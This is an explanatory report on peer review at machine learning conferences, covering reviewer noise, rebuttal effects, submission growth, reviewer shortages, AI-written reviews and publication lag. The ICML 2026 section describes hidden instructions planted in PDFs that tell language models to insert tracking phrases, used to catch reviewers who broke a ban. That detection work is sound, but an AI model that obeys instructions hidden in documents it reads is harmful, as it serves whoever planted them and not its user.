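The ratio v rose at ICLR from 2023 to 2025 because papers' ratings moved closer together, not because reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. ICLR used the same form and scale in those years, so its raw ratings are directly comparable. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among one paper's ratings fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The ratings up to 2025 therefore do not support the suspicion that overloaded reviewers became careless.

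The share of 8s, which meant a clear accept on that scale, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings, while the share of 5s, just below the threshold, rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. Papers averaging 6 or more fell from 21% of the pool to 13%, while the share of low ratings stayed near a third. Even reviewers who rated their confidence 4 or 5 agreed with each other much less, and the noise between two such reviewers rose from 2.7 to 3.9.

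This may have happened because a larger share of submissions were middling or because reviewers became reluctant to give an 8. The steady share of low ratings is some evidence against reviewers becoming harsher across the board, but both explanations would produce much the same pattern among high ratings.

The jump in 2027 has a different cause. The share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and Arbuzov and colleagues changed one feature of the simulated conference at a time to find out why. Noisier reviews accounted for only 0.7 points of the fall. The drop from nearly four reviews per paper to about three accounted for 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the change of scale for 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which they changed first. With 2027's noise alone, the simulated rejection rate for top-tenth papers is about 18.5%, so most of the rise from 17% to 25%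 comes from the change of scale and the smaller number of reviews.

Conferences control both of those, but reversing the cut in reviews by going back to 3.9 per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews, or some fifty working years. It would raise the share that belong from 58.5% to 60.8%. The 2027 ratings come from a snapshot taken on 6 November, early in the discussion, so any reviews that arrived later would shrink the loss.

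These figures describe how consistent reviewers' scores are, not how good the papers are. In the model, a paper's "quality" is whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common, including shared prejudices, so a paper that "belongs" is one that most reviewers would like. The model also assumes that the conference decides by first-round average scores. At ICLR 2025, area chairs decided after rebuttal and accepted only about three-quarters of the papers with the highest first-round scores.

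The group also has a reason to present the current system as beyond repair, because it is promoting a redesign. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* recommends a staged form of review, and the later noise paper argues that this would choose better papers for less work. But the noise estimates do not depend on the proposal, and anyone can redo them from public ratings.

### What rebuttal does to the scores

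ICLR reviewers can change their scores after reading the authors' reply and each other's reviews. OpenReview displays only the latest version, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, saved the scores at release in 2024 and 2025 and compared them with the final ones. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Only about 1% of scores went down, and the rest rose. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. Few of them had lost points, but other papers had overtaken them.

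Reviewers who change their scores are mostly those who started below their colleagues. Arbuzov and colleagues analysed the same archive and found that in 2025, reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. Papers with one isolated low score were accepted 53% of the time if the reviewer raised that score and 19% if not, though the records don't show whether the change influenced the decision or followed from it.

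Gao, Eger and colleagues (*Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, 2019) found a similar pull towards the group at ACL 2018, a major conference on language processing. A reviewer's final score depended largely on their first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Author responses had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers. Scores went down about as often as they went up, so the upward drift seen at ICLR does not happen at every conference.

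Reviewers agree more by the end of the review process. Among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Almost all of the increase came from papers that ICLR later accepted. Kargaran and colleagues found the same pattern in the gaps between reviewers' scores, which shrank by 48% for papers chosen for longer talks in 2025 and by about 6% for rejected papers.

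Greater agreement between reviewers is an improvement only if it brings their scores closer to the paper's true quality. A reviewer may raise a score because the authors cleared up a misunderstanding, or because the other reviewers were more enthusiastic. To estimate the effect of the second motive alone, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who learned nothing new about the paper. They replaced each simulated first-round score with the final score from a real review that had started at the same score and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

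Most of the increase in agreement could come from reviewers conforming to one another, and if nothing else happened, the list of accepted papers would get worse. Real reviewers, however, also get new information, since authors answer questions and run extra experiments. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), whose work Arbuzov and colleagues cite, found that reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors had replied and 2.7% when they had not. This evidence is only suggestive, because authors who expect a rejection are less likely to reply. A better test is the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which discussion hardly brought the two committees' scores closer together.

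### Why final scores show no trend

Huang studied ICLR over a longer period, 2017 to 2025, using essentially the same model, and found no robust evidence that ICLR's decisions were becoming less stable. Huang's main measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the paper and not from the reviewer, which is 1 / (1 + v) in the simple model. This share was 0.58 in 2017, when ICLR had fewer than 500 submissions, and between 0.38 and 0.48 in every later year, with no significant trend.

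Huang's result appears to contradict the rising noise that Arbuzov and colleagues report because Huang used final scores, whereas the noise rises in first-round scores. The two studies agree almost exactly on final scores. Converted to v, Huang's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34, and Arbuzov and colleagues' fits give 1.31, 1.42 and 1.34. Their first-round estimates for the same years are more than twice as high and rise from 2.73 to 3.58.

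Initial scores could have become less informative while final scores kept the same level of agreement, if reviewers adjusted their scores more each year during discussion. Among papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 17% of scores in 2023 and 30% in 2025. Huang's series also stops before the large intake and the four-level scale of 2027, and a slow trend could easily go undetected in only nine yearly figures.

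Excluding withdrawn papers can make reviewer noise appear to rise over time when it hasn't. In 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of ICLR papers but only 0.5% of the top tenth. The remaining papers are more alike, so the same disagreement among reviewers is larger relative to the differences between papers. Excluding withdrawn papers would raise Arbuzov and colleagues' first-round noise estimate for 2025 from 3.58 to 5.08. Withdrawals were becoming more common, so the distortion grew over time.

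Huang demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which the noise never changed. Dropping a growing share of the lowest-scored papers produced a steady, statistically significant decline in signal quality. The effect was similar in the real data. Among papers that reached a decision, disagreement between two simulated two-person committees rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang added the withdrawn papers, the rise was only 0.21 points a year, which is not distinguishable from zero. Both studies therefore count withdrawn papers when they estimate noise, wherever the records include their scores. The ICLR 2027 snapshot left some out, and restoring the 190 that had ratings would lower its noise from 4.21 to 4.14.

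Huang's simulated committees of four, based on final ICLR scores from 2021, disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed on 26.6%. The use of final scores may explain the lower rate. Simulated committees of three disagreed on 24.0%, close enough to the NeurIPS rate that the difference could be chance.

Huang worked backwards from the NeurIPS result and found it consistent with differences between papers accounting for 0.13 to 0.28 of the variation in scores. The estimate from that year's final ICLR scores was 0.38, but the five first-round figures from Arbuzov and colleagues, 0.19 to 0.27, fall inside Huang's range. This pattern would be expected if much of the agreement that reviewers reach in discussion doesn't carry over to other committees. It isn't proof, because NeurIPS and ICLR are different conferences and the simulated committees, unlike real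 area chairs, always made the same decision when given the same scores. When Huang added some randomness to the decisions, disagreement among committees of four rose to 25.7%, which would close the gap without any change in the scores.

The comparison also rules out reliable reviewers more easily than unreliable ones. Setting the paper's share at 0.7 produced far too little disagreement to match the NeurIPS experiments, while 0.2 matched well. Disagreement cannot rise much further once reviewers are very noisy, so the experiments put only a loose upper limit on how noisy they are.

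### The same score in different research areas

Conferences assign papers to specialists, and specialists in one area may share habits that reviewers in another area do not have, so a 6 from one group may mean something different from a 6 from another. The simple model leaves out this effect because it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared acceptance rates among papers with nearly the same average score. Among papers scoring around 5.0, the acceptance rate averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. Papers on chain-of-thought reasoning had even odds of acceptance at a score of about 4.9, the lowest of any topic. Papers on activation functions, the simple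 mathematical operations inside a neural network, needed about 5.75 for the same odds.

The eightfold gap at 5.0 overstates the typical difference. It compares the extremes of 55 topics, some of which will have unusually high or low acceptance rates by luck. It also pools six years, during which the score needed for acceptance fell, so a topic that boomed in 2026 would look easier than one that peaked in 2021. Within 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at a score of 5.0 was 6.2 percentage points. Chance accounts for a good deal of even that gap, since two topics with 70 papers each and the same true acceptance probability of 30% would differ by five points or more about half the time.

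Topics do seem to differ in how likely a paper with a given score is to be accepted. Adding topic to a model that already included score and year improved its predictions of acceptance by more than chance would explain, although the evidence is moderate (p = 0.018 after allowing for papers that belong to several topics). Xu and colleagues could not tell why. Area chairs may know that reviewers in some fields are generous and discount their scores, which would make decisions fairer. They may also favour fashionable topics. Two simple explanations found no support, since topics with a higher bar for acceptance did not have more confident reviewers, and fast-growing topics did not see larger falls in their acceptance rates.

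Reviewers' shared habits also complicate the noise estimates. If every reviewer in a field tends to be generous, the model's estimate of a paper's quality includes that generosity, because the paper's reviewers share it. Two reviews of a paper then agree partly because both reviewers come from the same field, so a correlation of 0.19 may overstate how much they agree about the paper itself.

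## How the growth in submissions strains reviewing

Reviews per paper at ICLR fell from nearly four to about three in the year that the number of papers it reviewed more than doubled. NeurIPS and ICML are also growing fast, and the supply of qualified reviewers has not kept up.

### Papers and reviewers

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports 9,467 for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports 30,709 for 2026, 42% more than the year before. ICLR submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, and ICML submissions from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

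Reviewers had rated 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027 by early November. That was about 14,000 more than the roughly 26,400 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated by extending the 54% annual growth of 2023 to 2025. *Nature* had reported that submissions looked set to exceed 60,000, so either that forecast was too high or many papers dropped out before anyone rated them.

If each paper received three reviews and each review took two hours, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours, or 92 working years. Three-quarters of that time went to papers that NeurIPS rejected. At three hours per review, which the same group assumed for ICLR, the total would be 138 working years. These are rough estimates because nobody has timed the reviewers.

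The number of papers matters less than the number per reviewer.

| Review round | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.90 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1.38 |
| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.22 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.61 |

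Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68%, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%. ICLR also nearly doubled its area chairs, from 823 to 1,634, so each had slightly fewer papers to handle. Conferences' reviewer counts are somewhat too high, because some people on the list never write a review. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote the 76,139 reviews, a little over four each on average.

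### Finding people to review

A conference that needs thousands more reviewers has to recruit people it would not have chosen before. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs recruited more area chairs through self-nomination forms than before, and more of the area chairs were new. The field had also broadened, and even experienced reviewers struggled with some new topics. Because some reviewers had colluded in earlier years, the chairs relied less on reviewers' bids on papers and more on OpenReview's automatic matching, which they thought introduced other errors.

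The chairs also noticed that some reviewers had begun raising their scores during the rebuttal just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in the private discussion. The chairs took this as a sign of fatigue. This is another reason to doubt that a higher score after rebuttal means a reviewer has changed their mind.

The shortage was most abrupt at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language processing conferences in several cycles a year. Authors can then commit their reviewed papers to a participating conference. Between January and May 2026, submissions rose by 62%, the number of reviewers by 23% and the number of area chairs by less than 1%, so the load rose from about seven papers per area chair to twelve.

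In ACL Rolling Review's May 2026 cycle, the editors could not count qualified reviewers until several days after the deadline, when they had checked the authors' records. They then relaxed the requirements for reviewers and gave authors with several submissions more papers to review. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), they apologised for the late notice and admitted that reviews might be worse. Many authors were angry because they had filled in a form asking for a light load, and learned only afterwards that it covered voluntary reviewing and not the reviewing they owed as authors. The editors refused to reduce anyone's load because they had nobody to take over the work, but they let authors withdraw without the usual penalty.

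### A loop between noise and submissions

Overloading reviewers may itself lead to more submissions. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (*PLOS Biology*), Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe how this could happen at journals. When submissions outgrow the pool of good reviewers, editors must ask those reviewers to do more or bring in less qualified ones. Reviews become less accurate, which gives weaker papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit and the shortage of good reviewers worsens.

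The model behind this assumes that each author has an imperfect private sense of how good their paper is. They submit to a prestigious journal if the reward for publishing there, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the burden of submitting. If the reward is five times the burden, anyone with a better than one-in-five chance will submit. Accurate reviewers would almost never accept a weak paper, so its author submits elsewhere, but noisy reviewers might accept it.

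The effect is easiest to calculate if authors know exactly how good their papers are. Suppose the journal has room for a fifth of all papers written, and the reward for acceptance is still five times the cost of submitting. With perfect reviewers, authors would submit only the best fifth of papers. If the typical reviewing error is half the typical difference in quality between a paper and the average one, about 33% of authors submit. If the error is as large as that difference, about 44% submit, and reviewers read more than twice as many papers as they would if they made no errors.

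Bergstrom and Gross then assume that reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows. In that case, anything that makes publication more valuable, such as employers giving more weight to top journals, brings in more papers than it would if reviewers stayed as accurate. A temporary surge also takes longer to die down, because the extra papers make reviewing less accurate, which encourages more submissions.

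Rejected papers add to the reviewing load when authors can resubmit them to other journals of the same rank. An author who trusts the reviewers learns from a rejection and may give up, while one who blames bad luck in the choice of reviewers tries the next journal. In the extreme case, authors know their papers' quality and can submit as many times as they like. They then submit only papers good enough for the available places, and all of these are eventually accepted. But if publication is worth five times the burden of each submission, the weakest of these papers is rejected four times on average first. The only effect of all this reviewing is to deter other authors from submitting weaker papers.

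Machine learning fits this part of the model well, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS draw on many of the same reviewers and a rejected paper can move from one to the next. It fits less well on capacity. The model's journal has a fixed number of places, so extra submissions make acceptance harder, which discourages some authors from submitting. Large machine learning conferences have mostly let the number of accepted papers grow with submissions, which removes much of this deterrent.

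Only some of the links in the model have been observed. The strain that more papers put on reviewers is well documented. Bergstrom and Gross cite studies from a range of fields in which, with one exception, reviewers became more likely to decline invitations, and figures from ICLR and ACL Rolling Review show the same strain at conferences.

Evidence that the strain on reviewing makes reviews less accurate is mixed. Decisions at NeurIPS were not measurably more arbitrary in 2021 than in 2014, and reviewers of the same ICLR paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023. The clearest loss of accuracy came with ICLR's changes for 2027, but its size has been estimated only by simulation.

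Nobody appears to have measured whether noisier decisions lead to more submissions in machine learning, which is the last link in the loop. The growth has other plausible causes, including a growing field and tools that make papers faster to write. ICLR's chairs say that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. Submission counts would look much the same whether the loop is strong or weak.

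### Room at NeurIPS 2025

Physical space could in principle restore a fixed limit on accepted papers. Some researchers suspected that it did in 2025, when NeurIPS rejected papers that area chairs had recommended for acceptance. The NeurIPS chairs said that space played a "negligible role". They accepted 5,290 papers, which was well below the venue's capacity, and the acceptance rate of 24.5% was in line with earlier years.

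The chairs confirm that they overturned recommendations and rejected papers with high ratings. In some cases, after the rebuttal, an area chair had found a serious problem that reviewers had missed, and the senior area chair agreed. Authors could not reply to these new objections, because a second rebuttal would have added weeks to the schedule. In 11 cases the chairs rejected a paper because one of its co-authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

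The chairs' explanation is plausible, but they did not publish how many recommendations they reversed or why. They had also told senior area chairs about the space constraint, which may have made some senior area chairs stricter before any final count. The fixed timetable seems to have hurt authors more than the size of the hall did.

### Machine-written papers and reviews

AI systems now make it much easier to produce something that looks like a research paper. ICLR's chairs said that users who cannot check a paper's claims are generating "paper-shaped objects", and that established researchers also feel pressure to use the tools to publish more.

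The share of the conference's text that comes from such tools is harder to establish. After public complaints about ICLR 2026, Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. It classified 9% of the papers as more than half AI text. A similar scan of the 2022 conference had labelled nearly every review as human-written.

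The contrast with 2022 is too large to be an artefact, but the exact shares are less certain. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished a person's wording. At this scale, even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations.

ICLR therefore used detectors to choose which reviews area chairs should check. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written, and the area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. ICLR also threatened to reject papers whose authors had used a language model extensively without disclosing it. It said it knew of possible cases in which authors had submitted several near-copies of one paper without citing the others.

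References to nonexistent papers gave firmer evidence. ICLR's software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair and then the program chairs checked each flagged paper, so at least three people saw it before ICLR rejected any paper. Authors could appeal. Checking references catches careless use of a model but not a fluent, pointless paper with a correct bibliography.

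### A trial of two rules at ICML 2026

Conferences have little control over how reviewers use AI in private, so ICML tested the effect of two rules. One banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Sunnie Kim, Wesley Deng and colleagues reported the results.

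For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to the looser rule. ICML picked a tenth of these at random and had them reviewed entirely under the ban. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and the mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

ICML also took 1,920 reviewers who had said either rule suited them and randomly assigned each to one of the two. On the 940 papers that had a reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% interval from -0.067 to 0.071.

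Many reviewers in the trial broke the rule they were under. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a sample of reviews by people randomly assigned to a rule, Pangram classified 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. So the ban changed what reviewers did, but many reviews under both rules probably involved a model. The near-zero effect is good evidence that choosing one of these rules over the other won't shift a conference's average scores, but poor evidence about what would happen if models wrote all the reviews, or none of them.

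To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML hid instructions in each PDF telling language models to include two particular phrases, drawn from about 170,000, in anything they wrote about the paper. The organisers caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions. Only 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were flagged, far below the rate in the survey. The method could catch only reviewers who gave the model the PDF and kept both phrases in the review, so someone who pasted in their own notes for polishing would not have been caught.

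The survey had 1,486 respondents out of nearly 20,000 eligible people, and ICML excluded those it had caught. Still, the results suggest a connection with the growth in submissions. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload and lack of time, and about three-quarters of those who had used a model said it saved them time.

Some organisers have tried to improve papers before reviewers see them. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICLR offered authors private AI feedback from 11 to 18 September. ICML and NeurIPS had offered the same tool earlier in the year. In ICML's survey, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Better drafts may save reviewers some effort, but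 they don't reduce the number of papers and might well increase it.

### Making authors review

The simplest way to keep the number of reviewers proportional to the number of papers is to require an author of each paper to review. For ICLR 2027, every submission must have an author who has published at one of a list of established venues and will review at least three papers. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. ICLR can reject the papers of authors who fail to review.

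Each paper needs about three reviews, so the rule produces enough reviews only if each paper supplies a different reviewer. But submissions often have authors in common. If one person is the only qualified reviewer on ten submissions, those papers need about thirty reviews and that person has to write only six. Papers with no qualified author supply no reviews, and at ICLR 2026 about 20% of submissions had no reviewer among their authors.

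ICML 2026 asked for a reviewer nomination with every paper and required anyone with four or more submissions to serve in some role. NeurIPS 2025 withheld reviews from authors who were late with their own. These penalties also affect coauthors who did nothing wrong, since a paper can be rejected because one author reviewed negligently. Mandatory reviewing also brings in people who would rather not review, and a conference can check whether a review has arrived much more easily than whether the reviewer thought about the paper.

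### Limits on submissions

*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes rules against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many small variations on one idea. ICML now treats all of an author's simultaneous submissions as prior work. Related papers must cite and discuss each other, and authors must attach anonymous copies for the reviewers. If a paper breaks these rules, ICML may reject every submission by any of its co-authors, including group leaders who knew nothing about it.

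ICLR went further and limited the number of papers per author. For 2027, each person may be an author on at most 20 papers, and on at most one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. If someone exceeds either limit, ICLR rejects their papers at random until they comply. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author. Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv has also capped how many papers an individual can submit.

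ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author affects very few authors, since fewer than 0.2% exceeded it the year before. The chairs found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but feared that a lower limit at short notice would hurt junior researchers whose supervisors put their own names on everything the group writes.

The one-paper limit is more contentious because it falls on people who have never published at a major venue. ICLR defended it by reporting that, of the 2026 papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, it had rejected a quarter before review and accepted the others at about half the usual rate. (A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, more than the 779 early rejections ICLR reported in total, so the two counts must use different definitions.) The chairs acknowledged that some of these papers were excellent. They also conceded that the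 rule would constrain researchers from other disciplines and junior researchers with good papers left over from earlier rejections, and would tempt qualified researchers to lend their names to papers they hadn't worked on.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* simulated the one-paper rule and found that it would block 3.6% of papers and save about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors in their first cycle led 76% of the blocked papers but made up only 29% of the pool. A much harsher limit of two papers per lead author would save 24% of the hours but would also keep out about 6% of the best papers.

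The simulation probably makes the one-paper rule look more arbitrary than it is. In the simulation, newcomers are as able as everyone else and a past acceptance is weak evidence of ability, but ICLR's real papers with no reviewer among their authors did much worse in review. The simulation's estimate of the savings is more credible. Even blocking every 2026 paper without a qualified author would have cut ICLR's submissions by only a fifth, in a period when they more than doubled.

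Conferences could also reject more papers without review. In Bergstrom and Gross's model of a single journal, this helps authors, readers and reviewers if the editors' quick judgements are reasonably accurate. But when several journals share reviewers, each gets the full benefit of an extra review while the added load on reviewers falls partly on the others, so all of them send out too many papers. A conference that acted alone would free up reviewers mostly for its competitors. ACL's committees are now considering limits on submissions for the first time in the association's history.

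## How long a paper takes to be published

Much of the burden on authors is the time publication takes. They wait for the next deadline, if the venue has one, and then for the reviews. Journals usually add time for revision and a second review. After acceptance, authors wait for the next issue or the conference. If the venue rejects the paper, they submit it to another venue and start again. Publication lag is the time from first submission to publication, so it includes all these delays except the wait for the first deadline.

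### Journal delays by field

*The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) compares nine fields using dates for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. Björk and Solomon grouped journals by field and into three sizes, picked five journals at random from each combination, and took 20 papers from each journal, working backwards from the end of 2012.

| Field | Submission to acceptance (months) | Acceptance to publication (months) | Total (months) |
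|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Earth science | 5.7 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

Papers in business and economics took twice as long to be published as papers in chemistry, and review accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Björk and Solomon cite Ellison's earlier finding that the average review time at five leading economics journals rose from 8.7 to 20.7 months between 1970 and 1999, mainly because papers went through more rounds of revision.

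An author's field is a poor guide to how long a particular paper will take. It explained only 12% of the variation in time to acceptance, while differences between papers in the same journal explained 56%, partly because some authors revise much faster than others. The wait after acceptance depended mostly on the journal, including its backlog and how often it came out. A small sample of seven journals that had been open access from the start published accepted papers in 1.8 months on average.

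Björk and Solomon could use only journals that print submission dates, and just over half of their sample came from Elsevier and Springer. They also measured publication lag from when a paper reached the journal that eventually accepted it. This leaves out any time it had spent at other journals, so the true lag was longer.

Journals have become faster at the production stage since then. The Publication Plan's *The reasons why publishing has become faster* (2023) reports a finding by the publishing analyst Christos Petrou that the average time from submission to publication fell from 199 days in 2011/12 to 163 in 2019/20. These totals are well below Björk and Solomon's, probably in part because Björk and Solomon dated papers by the issue and not by first appearance online. According to Journalology's *Speed and workloads*, much of the improvement came from the American Chemical Society and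 from MDPI, which in 2020 accepted papers in 36 days and published them five days later.

Waiting times still differ between fields. In 2022, biochemists waited about two months for acceptance and economists about seven, even after economics journals had sped up by nearly two months over 12 years, according to *Publishing Fast or Slow* (Petrou, 2024). Outside the top 5% of journals by citations, Petrou found no link between a journal's rank and its speed, although slow journals often attribute their delays to selectivity. Times also vary within a field. *Vet the journal before you submit* compared 39 journals that publish on zoological medicine and related subjects and found median times to publication ranging from 41 to 337 days.

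### Journals in computing and machine learning

Björk and Solomon did not treat computer science as a separate group. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), a proposal to replace journals with an open archive, lists computer science among the slow fields, with mathematics and economics. Individual journals can be quick. At one engineering journal, the average time from submission to online publication fell from 59 weeks in 2008 to 16 in 2022, according to the IEEE Instrumentation and Measurement Society's *TIM Metrics* (2025). The *INFORMS Journal on Data Science* had a median review time of 67 days for 2025 submissions that editors did not reject outright (INFORMS, 2026).

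In 2025, a paper that went to reviewers at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) had a 20.9% chance of acceptance at the first attempt, after about 20 weeks, according to JAIR's *Transparent Publishing* (2026). JAIR rejects papers that need major revisions but encourages resubmission, and it accepts 67.3% of the resubmissions. Assuming the authors take six weeks to revise, the second review takes about 16 weeks.

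JAIR's figure of 41.7 weeks for the expected time to acceptance is the time for papers that are resubmitted (20.1 + 6 + 15.6 weeks). Its percentages imply that just over a third of accepted papers get in at the first attempt, so the average is about 34 weeks. Its editors reject roughly four in five submissions within two weeks. JAIR also warns that reviewing slows down when the big AI conferences are reviewing, because they use many of the same reviewers.

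Sources conflict on how long the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), the field's best-known journal, takes to review a paper. JMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average of around three months to a decision. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) puts JMLR's median time to the first reviews and recommendation alone at over 200 days in 2021. The two figures may cover different sets of papers. The plots published by JMLR (2026) cover only papers that editors send to reviewers, and an average that also included quick rejections would be much lower. An author whose paper goes out for review should probably expect to wait more than three months, but the 200-day figure is five years old.

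Cho and colleagues edited *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022 that competes with the conferences and accepts submissions year-round. In 2024 its median time to a decision was 97 days for papers of conference length and 113 days for longer ones, while NeurIPS took 126 days. TMLR would take 60 to 70 days if all editors and reviewers met their deadlines, but editors often complained that they could not find responsive reviewers. The median had risen by six days since 2023.

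TMLR's instructions imply that a decision should come about five weeks after a paper's third review. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) used OpenReview's timestamps to measure this stage for 4,865 papers and found that the median was 45 days and 82.5% of papers took longer than the instructions imply. The rejection rate was about 28% however long authors waited, so Robertson called the extra time pure delay. That may be right, although a long discussion could improve a paper without changing the decision. TMLR also closes to new submissions for about a month around the end of each year (TMLR, 2026).

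### Two conference calendars

NeurIPS and ICLR both take about seven months from paper deadline to conference, but they divide the time differently.

| Stage | NeurIPS 2026 | Days since deadline | ICLR 2027 | Days since deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper due | 6 May | 0 | 25 September | 0 |
| Authors see reviews | 22 July | 77 | 5 November | 41 |
| Discussion with authors ends | 3 August | 89 | 18 November | 54 |
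| Decisions | 24 September | 141 | 16 December | 82 |
| Main conference opens | 8 December | 216 | 26 April 2027 | 213 |

(The opening date for ICLR follows from its workshops, which fill the fourth and fifth days of the conference on 29 and 30 April.)

Reading the papers takes up a small part of this time. NeurIPS gave reviewers about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. Bidding and assigning papers took the three weeks before that. In July, emergency reviews took a week, and area chairs then had nine days to write their first summaries. Authors had five days to write a rebuttal. Area chairs finished their recommendations on 17 August, and authors waited another 38 days for decisions.

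ICLR scheduled decisions 120 days after the deadline for its 2026 conference and 82 days after it for 2027. Reviewers have a week less, the discussion with authors shrank from 22 days to 13, and the private stage after the discussion shrank from 50 days to 28. Authors will learn the result sooner but won't present their papers any sooner, because they will then wait 131 days for the conference, compared with 75 at NeurIPS.

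Conference deadlines also create a wait before submission. The NeurIPS deadline falls 142 days before ICLR's, and the next NeurIPS deadline comes about 223 days after ICLR's. A paper finished on a random day of the year would wait 96 days on average for the next of these deadlines, or six months if its authors considered only one of the two conferences. Considering ICML as well shortens the wait. In practice researchers plan their work around deadlines, so they spend much of the wait on extra experiments, and some papers go in before they are ready.

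Conference deadlines can also leave rejected authors little time to resubmit. NeurIPS sent out its decisions on 24 September, and ICLR's paper deadline was the next day. Authors rejected by NeurIPS could go straight to ICLR only if they had already registered an abstract there by 18 September. Authors who disliked their NeurIPS reviews in July could instead withdraw and spend two months revising for ICLR, giving up their chance at NeurIPS.

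### What a rejection costs

A simple formula gives the average wait for authors who keep submitting until someone accepts the paper. Suppose each round accepts it with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The paper then needs 1/p rounds on average. The first decision arrives after d months, and each later one arrives g months after the one before, so:

- expected wait = d + (1/p − 1)g

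Four months is a reasonable value for both d and g. Decisions take 4.6 months at NeurIPS 2026 and 2.7 at ICLR 2027, and an author who submits to the field's three main conferences in turn has a deadline every four months on average. With d = g = 4, the formula simplifies to 4/p months.

| Chance of acceptance in each round | Average wait (months) | Papers still not accepted after a year |
|---|---|---|
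| 20% | 20.0 | 51% |
| 27.4% (ICLR 2026) | 14.6 | 38% |
| 30% | 13.3 | 34% |
| 40% | 10.0 | 22% |
| 60% | 6.7 | 6% |

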